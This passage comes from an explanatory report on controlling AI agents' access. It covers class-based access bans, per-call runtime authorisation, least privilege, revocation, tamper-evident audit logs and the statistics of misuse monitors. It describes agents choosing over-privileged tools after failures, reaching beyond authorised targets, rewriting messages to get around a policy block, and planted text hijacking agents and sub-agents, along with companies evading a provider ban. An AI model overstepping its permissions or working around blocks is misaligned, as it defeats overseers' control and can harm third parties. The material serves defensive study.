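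Other parts of the law are cruder. The conviction rule covers any crime punishable by more than a year in prison, so a microbiologist with a decades-old fraud conviction falls into the same class as someone convicted of a violent crime. The section exempts authorised US government activity but provides no waiver for individual researchers. It still cites a provision on terrorism sponsors that Congress repealed in 2018, although similar wording survives elsewhere in the Code.

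The pathogen rules also cover people outside the restricted class, who must register before they may possess a listed biological agent. Anyone who transfers one to a person they know or have reasonable cause to believe is unregistered faces up to five years in prison. AI providers' limits on resale are similar, but the penalty for breaking them is the loss of an account or contract.

### What class rules gain and what they cost

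Class rules can be quick to apply. A provider that already knows where a customer has its headquarters needs only one check, while a full review of the customer's staff, clients and purposes might take weeks. Class rules are also useful when the provider can't tell what a customer intends. Two firms can submit the same application and run the same scans while only one plans to hand the results to an intelligence service.

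Individual review is even less informative when an operator could be legally compelled to break the rules. The firm's director may honestly intend to follow every rule, and a reviewer may correctly believe her, but she can't guarantee that she would defy a lawful order her parent company receives next year. If such orders are a serious possibility, ownership matters even if the firm has a clean record.

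A rule meant for one class can end up restricting everyone when the provider doesn't know who belongs to the class. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, to make sure it complied. The order also covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that companies could also have to control indirect use, for example by foreign contractors whose requests reach the model through an autonomous agent. About two weeks later the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide (Fortune, 2026).

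Even when a provider can identify the class perfectly, a ban may exclude many honest operators for each misuser it stops. In an invented example, a provider has 100,000 operators, and 100 of them (0.1%) misuse their agents. One class of 2,000 operators has a misuse rate of 0.5%, five times the average. Banning that class would stop 10 misusers but also exclude 1,990 honest operators, or 99.5% of the class.

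| Policy for the class | Misusers stopped | Honest operators excluded | Honest operators excluded per misuser stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, and nobody hides | 10 | 1,990 | 199 |
| Ban, and six misusers hide their ownership | 4 | 1,990 | About 498 |
| Individual review that catches seven misusers and wrongly rejects 5% of honest members | 7 | About 100 | About 14 |

A ban doesn't affect the other 90 misusers, who are outside the class. As with entry requirements, the ban is worthwhile only if one misuser would do more harm than 199 honest operators would do good. That is conceivable for attacks on power grids but much less likely for ordinary coding help.

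To defend a ban, a provider also needs to know the class's actual misuse rate, not only that it is five times the average. If *r* is the share of a class that commits misuse, a complete ban excludes (1 − *r*)/*r* honest members for each misuser. This is 199 if the average rate is 0.1% and the class rate is 0.5%, but only one if the rates are 10% and 50%.

The second row of the table shows the effect of disguise. Determined misusers have a much stronger reason to fake their ownership than honest members usually do, so a ban can remove the honest members and leave the worst ones in place, disguised as ordinary customers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reported that companies including Ant Financial and ByteDance had allegedly kept using Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud services and other workarounds. Others buy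 from grey-market resellers, which the identity company Okta has documented. Anthropic was reportedly expanding its detection systems and closing the accounts it found.

These reports show that a provider can't relax its monitoring of everyone else after it bans a class of operators. We can't tell from them whether the ban failed, because nobody has published how many companies it kept out.

### What would justify a class rule

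A class rule first needs a measured difference in risk between the class and other operators. The public evidence for the ownership rule does not establish one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot had earlier rejected suggestions that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

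The count of two hundred million is large, but it doesn't show what share of Chinese-owned operators took part, or how often other operators do the same thing. The ban also distorts the sample, because the members of the class who still use Claude are mostly those willing to break its terms. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* described a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation had spread into mainstream industry there. The article added that distillation is legal and prevalent elsewhere too. This evidence makes a higher rate among Chinese-owned operators plausible, but it doesn't measure the difference. Any difference in compulsion may be impossible to measure, since companies would rarely disclose secret orders, so a provider would have to argue from the law itself.

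The provider should also restrict a class only if no less restrictive test would work about as well. Such a test may exist for distillation. The same Business Times article cited unnamed sources who said that safeguards against distillation had slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot. Those safeguards respond to what an account does, so a provider can apply them to everyone. They are less helpful against compulsion, because a firm might behave perfectly until it is ordered to do otherwise.

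A provider could still narrow the ban. The US computing rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres, which leaves more room for small users. An AI provider could similarly refuse elevated access to a class of operators but still sell them the ordinary service, or offer them only products that return finished results. A firm that never controls the model has less to hand over if its government makes demands.

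Excluded operators also need access to individual review, where they can show that the rule misclassifies them or that their case carries less risk. OpenAI partly provides for this by occasionally making individual exceptions to its Red rule, but individuals can't apply for one. Anthropic's ownership announcement mentions no exceptions or review. Review would be most useful for borderline cases, such as a company with a passive 51% investor who can't appoint the board.

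Finally, the provider should set a date to reconsider the rule, because models, laws and ownership patterns change. Anthropic's announcement does not include a review date. Each year, the provider could check how many applicants the rule excluded, how many members of the class hid their membership, and whether newer safeguards have made the ban unnecessary.

Under these conditions, a provider could reasonably refuse Red Team Access to the firm with the new Shanghai owner, because the tier permits real attacks and no promise from the firm would remove the risk of compulsion. Refusing the firm help with everyday code review is much harder to justify given the evidence published so far.

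## Enforcing a tier while the agent runs

Suppose the hospital's penetration testers have passed vetting and joined a tier that permits real attacks. Their contract still covers only two hospital networks and the copy of the patient portal. The easiest way to set this limit for the agent is to write it in the prompt, the text instructions the model receives. The agent will probably stay within the limit most of the time. But the model's behavior also depends on everything else it reads during the job, including error messages and any text an attacker has planted in a file.

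*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine. It warns that later text can override security guidance that only the model applies, and proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats a user. A user's program can open a protected file only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the user's permissions and may refuse. In an agent, the kernel's counterpart is the runtime, the software that carries out the model's requests. No argument the model produces for logging in to the payroll company has any effect if the runtime only checks the request against a list that the model can't edit.

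### The check on a single tool call

A model relies on the runtime to carry out actions such as logging in. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments such as an address or a scanning speed, and the runtime executes it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding whether to authorise each call before it runs, instead of deciding once when the agent starts.

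The check has to trace each call to a task that an authorised person set. The person who set the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the password and the server that receives the request may all be separate parties, so a valid password doesn't show that the person wanted this particular action. Security engineers call this failure the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own wide authority on behalf of someone who has less. For example, text planted in a hospital file might tell the agent to send its findings to an outside address. The author of that text has no authority over the test the agent is running, but the agent does.

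The procedure below denies a call unless it passes every test.

```
check(call):
    DENY if the operator, agent or session is unknown or revoked
    DENY if no open task from an authorised person covers the call
    DENY if the credential is missing, expired or revoked

    target = the real machine or record that the call would reach
    limits = only what the tier, the operator, the resource owner,
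             the task and any parent agent ALL permit

    DENY if the tool, action, target or any argument is outside limits
    ASK  if the action needs approval and nobody has approved this exact call
    otherwise ALLOW

run(call):
    decision = check(call)
    if decision is ASK and the responsible person approves:
        record the approval for this exact call
        decision = check(call)     # conditions may have changed meanwhile
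    if decision is ALLOW:
        carry out the call
        return only the data that the task needs
    otherwise return a refusal
```

Suppose the agent requests a scan of the portal copy at five requests per second. The runtime finds a session that a named tester opened, an open task for the portal and a scanning credential that expires at noon. It also confirms that the portal's address is on the hospital's list. The contract allows up to ten requests per second, so the runtime runs the scan. If the agent next requests an exploit that could crash the portal, the call may pass the same checks and still need a supervisor's approval.

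Later the agent finds a payroll password on a hospital server and tries to log in with it. The session and the task are still valid, but the runtime never issued that password for this task, so it denies the call. If the agent instead sends the password through a general web tool it is allowed to use, that call fails too, because the payroll company's address is outside the limits. The runtime shouldn't refer either call to the supervisor, since nobody at the firm or the hospital can consent on the payroll company's behalf.

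The line about the real target matters because names can be misleading. In the Irregular incident, a fictional target had the same name as a real website. A check of the name alone would have passed, but checking the actual address against a list of test machines could have stopped the attack. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, ZTAC, that identifies the real object before deciding whether to allow an operation, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches the same object.

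A check on tool calls can also miss what happens inside a tool. If the agent writes and runs a program that logs in to a service, the runtime may detect only the request to run the program, not the login. The firm also needs network controls that block anything on the agent's machine from connecting to unlisted addresses.

### Least privilege at five levels

An agent can have too much authority even if every call it makes is within the contract. Least privilege applies at each of the following levels.

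| Level | Limit in the hospital test | What the limit prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The agent gets a scanner but no email tool | Planted text making it email the findings to a stranger |
| Call | It may use the account tool to test a login, but not to reset a password | Locking hospital staff out |
| Argument | It may scan only listed addresses, at up to ten requests per second | Reaching the payroll company or overloading the portal |
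| Data returned | A database test returns the number of exposed records without patients' names | Patient data ending up in a report or a later call |
| Delegation | A sub-agent that drafts the report may read findings but not scan | A drafting error starting another attack |

Ordinary credentials often give an agent much more access than its task needs. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service that stores software projects in repositories. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. With one common type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them in every repository the user can reach.

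An organisation can narrow an agent's permissions by task or by role, in which case every agent in the finance department gets the finance permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared the two approaches using 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict these permissions from the task description, then tested it on the other 100. The scoring gave the most dangerous permissions three times the weight of the least dangerous.

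Compared with an agent that held all 15 permissions, role limits removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding the task predictor raised this to 84.4%, but the measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed as an improvement. At its main setting, the predictor withheld at least one necessary permission from 21% of tasks. Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, which did so on only 11% of tasks but granted something unnecessary on 42%, compared with 23% for the predictor. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must withhold necessary permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No tested setting of either model met both conditions.

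The predictor also bases its permissions on the task description, so an attacker who can rewrite the description can obtain whatever permissions the new version calls for. For the testing firm, this method would work best if the contract set a fixed limit on permissions and the agent had a quick way to request a missing one within that limit.

### Agents don't reliably choose the weaker tool

Narrow permissions would matter less if agents always picked the least powerful tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) found that 6 of 11 agents chose over-privileged tools in more than 30% of 544 simulated scenarios, a result other papers often cite. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. The researchers made ordinary tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection,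 and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a scenario against the agent if it used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, did this in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT‑5.2 and GLM‑5 stayed below 10%. Models used powerful tools more often after failures. GPT‑5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, but in 13 it switched to one after a single ordinary tool failed, and in 35 it switched after two had failed. This matters for penetration testing, where failed attempts are routine.

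These percentages don't measure how often agents overreach in real jobs, because the researchers built every scenario to include the temptation. The study also predates the flagship models of autumn 2026. But it does show that some agents will use authority they don't need, even without an attacker or a hostile instruction.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models and labeled each tool with its type of access and a privilege score from 1 to 10. The labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave response times had no such effect, so the models were apparently responding to the privilege information. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until each ordinary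 tool had failed once.

Labels worked better alongside an instruction to use the least privilege necessary. In the largest improvement, the share of tasks that a model finished without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. That model still used a powerful tool or failed to finish in almost half the scenarios. Labels are easy to add and worth using, but the firm should also remove any tool the agent doesn't need.

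### Short-lived credentials and sub-agents

Short-lived credentials limit how long a misbehaving agent, or a thief who steals them, can use them. GitHub, for example, can issue connected applications tokens that expire after an hour and work only on named repositories. But if the runtime issues a new token every hour without checking again whether the agent should have access, the agent in effect has permanent access.

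The firm can also keep passwords away from the model. In some of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, a separate program holds the credentials, confirms that the requested operation matches what the user approved, and then carries it out. The agent gets the result without seeing the password, so it can't copy the password into a report or reveal it to an attacker.

Agents often divide a job among sub-agents, and each sub-agent should get only the permissions that its parent holds and its own part of the job needs. As a formula, the rule is

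*A*(child) ⊆ *A*(parent) ∩ *N*(subtask),

where *A* is the authority an agent holds and *N* is the authority the subtask needs. Without this rule, the parent could get around its own limits by delegating. An agent barred from the payroll company could start a sub-agent with unrestricted network access and have it log in instead. Some tokens enforce part of the rule through cryptography, because anyone who holds one can add restrictions before passing it on but can't remove any. This keeps authority from growing along the chain, although the first token may already be too broad.

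A sub-agent may also have trouble telling what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in the company's coding agent, the parent's instruction appears to the sub-agent as though it were the user's message, so a task the parent invented looks fully authorised. Anthropic has a second model review the instruction before the handover, while the model can still compare it with the user's request. The same model reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results go back, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it. The first review can block the handover, but the second only attaches a warning.

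*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) points out that narrow, harmless permissions can become harmful when agents combine them. One agent might read patient records and write notes to a shared folder, while another reads the folder and posts updates to a public website. Together they could leak the records, though neither could alone. An agent with no access to the records might also be able to approve another agent's access. The paper presents a mathematical model with an illustrative example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

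The proposal by Parkinson and colleagues for elastic least privilege includes a possible defence that forbids a session from combining untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out or change something. The session stays marked as having had access to the data even after the agent gives up that access, because the data may still be in the model's context. Sub-agents inherit these marks. The rule would block some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception.

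### How much protection human approval gives

When the check returns ASK, a person has to decide. People who see many of these requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The most cited evidence is that users approved 93% of prompts. That figure comes from one sentence in Anthropic's account of Claude Code, which gives no sample size, period or method.

The figure shows that users reject few requests, but not that they approve dangerous ones, because most requests may be safe. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, more than the users did. A user who rejected 70 of the 1,000 might have caught anywhere from none to all ten of the dangerous prompts.

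Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later, more direct test. An outside research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

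The testers knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an engineer protecting a real hospital. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces these prompts. Even so, a catch rate this low makes it hard to treat routine approval as a strong safeguard.

The replacement is the same reviewing model that checks handovers. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It blocked 89% of the planted commands in the experiment. In Anthropic's earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases of agents overreaching. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger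 but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

People may review requests more carefully when they get fewer, more informative ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. Some of that gap must come from disagreements about how to do the work, not from safety concerns. But the firm could ask its supervisor to approve a plan for attacking the portal and then interrupt her only for actions that could damage it. Each request should show the real target and the likely effect, using the runtime's records instead of the agent's description.

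Commercial agents still depend heavily on asking users for approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Four of the five relied on frequent approval requests at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though the user had chosen "Needs approval". The tests took place in May and June 2026, and the companies may have changed the products since.

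Twelve of the research proposals reduce the work of setting permissions, eleven define their rules in formal mathematical or logical terms, and twelve enforce the rules without leaving the decision to a model. None fully does all three, so a firm can't yet expect any one of these systems to be easy to use, precise and predictable.

### Making a revocation take effect

When the provider, the firm or the hospital withdraws access, it needs to stop everything that still depends on it. Cancelling the firm's API key may leave a tester's login session open. Ending that session may leave a sub-agent running with its own token, or a scan waiting in a queue. The agent may also have saved patient data or opened accounts with outside services, as GPT‑5.6 Sol did during the AI Security Institute's test. Whoever shuts down the work needs a record of each of these and of the permission it came from.

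An agent can make many calls before a tier change takes effect. OpenAI says project changes take effect in 15 minutes, though an emergency block might work faster or slower. In 15 minutes, an agent that makes one call every two seconds could make 450 calls, and ten sub-agents at the same speed could make 4,500. Credentials can add further delay. If a server checks only a token's expiry time, a one-hour token issued just before revocation will work for almost another hour.

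The firm should therefore start with the controls that act fastest. It can set the runtime to reject all further calls and block the agent's machine from the network, while the hospital disables the test accounts. With the agent stopped, they can then cancel tokens, end sessions and clear queues. If someone is using a stolen credential from another machine, stopping the firm's runtime won't help, and the most urgent step is for the hospital to disable the accounts.

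A shared sub-agent, such as one that drafts reports for both the hospital and another client, needs more care. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that withdraws one line of delegation but keeps a shared agent available as long as another valid line leads to it. The firm could use this to cut the sub-agent off from the hospital's findings while it keeps working on the other client's report. If the sub-agent itself may be compromised, the firm should stop it completely.

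Many systems make even simple revocation difficult. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals and found that only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. They also found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but reopening an old session restored it.

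### Authority that depends on current evidence

A permission can become unsafe even if nobody breaks a rule. The provider might let the firm's agent run exploits without approval because tests showed the model stays within its assigned targets. If the provider then updates the model, the test results are still valid for the old model but may not hold for the new one.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system for such cases. A person sets an upper limit on an agent's authority. Within that limit, the system grants only the authority that current evidence supports, and it checks separately whether each piece of evidence is valid and whether it applies to present conditions. After the model update, the agent might keep its permission to scan but lose its permission to run exploits until it passes new tests.

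The system numbers each version of the agent's authority, so it can also reject queued actions that were approved under an earlier version. Shajari describes a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41. While the order waits, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and creates version 42. The final checkpoint rejects the old order, and the agent must request approval again. This works only if the checkpoint is close enough to the action to stop it.

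Shajari ran software tests of the design in a simulated trading system. Authority shrank and recovered as intended, and the checkpoint rejected outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker. This is evidence that the program follows its rules in one setting. Whether the rules prevent harm depends on how well the safety tests predict an agent's behaviour, which the study didn't measure. The system also relies on someone recording what each permission depends on. If nobody records that the firm's permission assumed a certain model version, updating the model won't trigger a review.

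The elastic proposal from Parkinson and colleagues relies on time limits and a budget instead. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and borrows more for a limited period, drawing on a budget that refills gradually. Borrowing uses more of the budget as a session approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the session already has, the amount deducted is multiplied by 1/(1 − φ). With one of the three dangerous properties the multiplier is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the third however much budget remains. When the budget runs out, the agent returns to its starting permissions. An attacker could make the agent waste its budget, which would interrupt honest work but wouldn't give the agent more authority. Parkinson and colleagues haven't built or tested the full system.

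The testing firm could adopt a simpler version of these ideas now. The agent's permission to run exploits could expire every day and whenever the model version, the hospital's target list or the responsible supervisor changes. A person would have to confirm that the original reasons still hold before renewing the permission.

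## Detecting a breach: records, signals and false alarms

Suppose one of those controls fails, and the payroll company finds a login from the testing firm's machine at 2:14 a.m. The records that the firm, the provider and the hospital were already keeping determine whether anyone can tell if this was misuse, a stolen account or the agent acting unprompted.

### What the records must contain

As Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auditable Agents*, an audit can find that an action complied with a rule, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to tell. The record is insufficient if the log omits something the rule depends on. For example, if a supervisor must approve every exploit and the log has no field for approvals, auditors can't tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many entries it contains.

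| Record | Question it answers about the payroll login | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and agent identity | Whose session was it, and which agent or sub-agent acted? | Nobody can separate the tester's actions from the agent's |
| Task authorisation | Who set the task, and did it cover the payroll company? | An order to attack looks the same as the agent's own choice |
| Tool calls and arguments | Which address did the agent contact, and what did it send? | The log shows a web request but not its target |
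| Credentials used | Did the runtime issue the password, or did the agent find it? | Nobody knows which passwords to cancel |
| Results | Did the login succeed, and what data came back? | A failed attempt looks the same as an intrusion |
| Changes to permissions | Had anyone widened the target list or switched off a check? | Investigators may apply the wrong rules |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that systems often log an agent's calls on a user's behalf as if the user had made them. It recommends credentials with separate identifiers for the person and the agent. Identifying individual users can also keep a suspension from affecting a suspect's colleagues. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if a customer labels each end user's requests, OpenAI may be able to suspend one suspicious user, but without those labels it may suspend the whole organisation.

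The log should include calls that the runtime refused. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, hits a policy block, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log shows only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working around the block. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends logging the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This could help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate override, although an agent's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted.

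No single party has all six records. The provider receives the prompts, the model's tool calls and any results the runtime sends back, but it can't see everything a program does after the runtime starts it. The runtime has the credentials and permissions, while the hospital and the payroll company know what reached their servers. These records would be much easier to match if each task had a number that was included in every call.

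An intruder may also alter the log. Pirch and colleagues report that most agents write to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, and they recommend letting only the runtime write to it. Nian and colleagues describe a stronger protection called hash-chaining, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry. Changing one entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so an outside party should hold a copy of a recent code. In Nian and colleagues' tests, checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a negligible delay for most agents.

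Even an unaltered log can be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking any claim that a log is complete against a record that the agent does not write. If the firm's log lists 209 connections to the portal copy and the hospital's server lists 212, the firm's log is missing three. This comparison wouldn't reveal a connection to the payroll company, whose server has its own log.

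### Hard and inferred violations

A computer can establish some breaches from these records alone. If the target list leaves out the payroll company and the log shows a connection to it, the agent went outside its limits. This is a hard violation, an act that a stated rule forbids and that the records can prove. An inferred violation depends on a judgement about purpose. For example, an agent might scan only permitted addresses but also collect personal details about the hospital's executives. A tester might want these details for an authorised phishing exercise or for blackmail.

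Providers need to monitor for suspicious purposes as well as broken hard rules because, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, nobody can give a monitor a complete list of harmful intents in advance. A broken rule doesn't show who is to blame, but the provider can block a forbidden connection immediately and look for the cause later. When the only evidence is a suspicious purpose, the provider has more reason to ask for an explanation before acting, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait.

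### What each stage of detection sees

Detection starts with a real-time classifier, a program that scores each request or response and can block it before it causes harm. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage version for stopping jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The first stage uses little compute and checks every exchange, sending suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. It can therefore raise many false alarms without refusing honest users. According to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, the first stage flags about 5.5% of exchanges, but the whole system wrongly refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 0.38% for the previous system.

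These rates are per exchange, and a busy agent produces thousands of exchanges. If false refusals occurred independently at a rate of 0.05%, an honest account with 2,000 exchanges would have a 63% chance of at least one. A provider that suspended accounts after a single flag would soon lose many of its busiest honest customers. OpenAI instead suspends access when suspicious activity passes a threshold, and acknowledges that legitimate security work may occasionally trigger its checks. A classifier given only one exchange also can't distinguish the penetration testers' request for an exploit from a criminal's if both use the same words.

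An account's history can reveal a purpose that no single request does. *Magnet* (2026) gives the example of a login page and code for sending email, which look harmless separately but more suspicious when the same user asks for both. It argues against reducing each user's history to one harm score, because ordinary activity dilutes the rare signals. Suppose an account has 997 exchanges that score 0.01 and three that score 0.8. Its average is about 0.012, barely above the 0.010 of an account with nothing suspicious. *Magnet* recommends tracking separate capabilities that a user could later combine. This approach requires the provider to keep the history, and it misses work that a user divides among several accounts.

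Providers can look for links between accounts, such as shared network addresses or similar requests. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that groups related conversations from different accounts. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attack campaigns, compared with 55% for a monitor that examined one conversation at a time. Both had a false refusal rate of about 1.5%. The advantage shrinks as the ratio of harmless to harmful conversations rises, and that ratio is probably much higher in a real service.

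Some accounts linked to a breach may not have been used to break the rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine accounts belonging to a group in Russia that was developing software for military drones. The group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. An account can also have more than one user. Another account in the report belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

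Human investigators can combine these signals with evidence from outside the account, such as a contract, a company's ownership or a call to the owner of a target. One user in Anthropic's report asked Claude for help with price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Each task seemed mundane, but the user's briefings to a director showed that the requests were part of a plan to get around European trade controls. Investigators can read only a small fraction of accounts, so they usually depend on an earlier stage to select which ones to read.

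Outsiders may notice effects that the provider can't see. The payroll company could spot an unfamiliar login even if the firm had lost its entire log. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reports alongside the company's own proactive detection. Reports from outsiders often come after the harm, as when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. Victims may also not know whom to tell. The testing firm can help by giving the hospital a list of the addresses its agent will use and a phone number that someone answers at night.

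### Why most flags can be wrong

When breaches are rare, even an accurate monitor mostly flags honest operators. Suppose a provider has 10,000 operators, 20 of whom (0.2%) are in breach. Its monitor catches 90% of the operators in breach and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 18 of the 20, along with about 100 of the 9,980 honest operators, so only about 15% of the flagged operators are in breach.

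The provider then applies a second check to everyone the monitor flagged. It confirms 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones, which leaves about 16 operators in breach and 5 honest ones still flagged. Of the remaining flags, 76% are correct, but the two checks together miss about 4 of the 20 breaches, compared with 2 with the monitor alone.

The same calculation is easier to extend if we use odds. Before any check, the odds that an operator is in breach are 20 to 9,980, or 1 to 499. A flag multiplies the odds by

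*L* = (share of operators in breach that the check flags) / (share of honest operators that it flags).

*L* is 0.90/0.01 = 90 for the first monitor and 0.90/0.05 = 18 for the second check. After both, the odds are 1,620 to 499, which gives the same 76%.

We can multiply these numbers only if the two checks err independently. Suppose 40 of the 100 honest operators flagged by the first monitor are penetration testers, whose work often triggers the second check too. If the second check flags 80% of these testers and 5% of the other 60 operators, 35 honest operators remain flagged instead of 5. Its *L* falls from 18 to about 2.6, and only 32% of the remaining flags are correct. The second check could still have a 5% error rate among honest operators in general, so the provider would have to measure the rate among honest operators that the first monitor had already flagged.

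| Invented example | Operators in breach flagged | Honest operators flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 operators, first monitor only | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| With an independent second check | 16 | 5 | 76% |
| With a second check that shares the first monitor's errors | 16 | 35 | 32% |
| Stricter tier of 1,000 operators, 20 in breach, first monitor only | 18 | 10 | 65% |
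| Same tier, but the monitor flags 5% of honest members | 18 | 49 | 27% |

Two models trained on similar examples will probably share many errors. A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence, such as the hospital's confirmation that it ordered the test. Shared errors also reduce the benefit when a provider runs two monitors in parallel and investigates a flag from either. If each monitor independently misses 10% of breaches, together they miss only 1%, but if both miss the same breaches, they still miss 10%.

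The fourth row of the table might describe a tier for operators demoted after earlier violations. Its base rate is 2%, ten times the earlier rate, so the first monitor's flags are correct 65% of the time. Monitoring is harder in a tier that permits offensive security work, because vetting should lower the base rate and honest members do many things that resemble attacks. The last row shows that more false alarms can cancel most of the benefit of a higher base rate.

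A monitor whose flags are usually wrong can still be useful, because investigating 118 operators is much easier than investigating 10,000. At three hours each, the reviews would take one person about nine weeks. But if the provider automatically suspended everyone flagged, it would cut off 100 honest operators to stop 18 in breach.

Providers publish little data that outsiders could use to replace these invented numbers with real ones. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives some. Between January and June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be higher than 0.4%, since some honest users won't bother to appeal, but it could also be well below 11%, because people who believe they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. The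 figures cover all violations, not just misuse of agents. Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months, and the eightfold rise may have more to do with mass-produced accounts or changes in enforcement than with individual misuse.

### The 832 banned accounts

The most detailed public data on cyber misuse of an AI model also come from bans. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers chose these accounts from the year's bans because the records were detailed enough to classify each user's techniques under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They found 13,873 instances of 482 techniques.

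They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They added these components instead of multiplying them, so an account that had produced working malware could score highly even without a known victim.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users also shifted towards activity inside networks they had already entered. Searches for valid accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while phishing, which attackers use to get in, fell by 8.6%.

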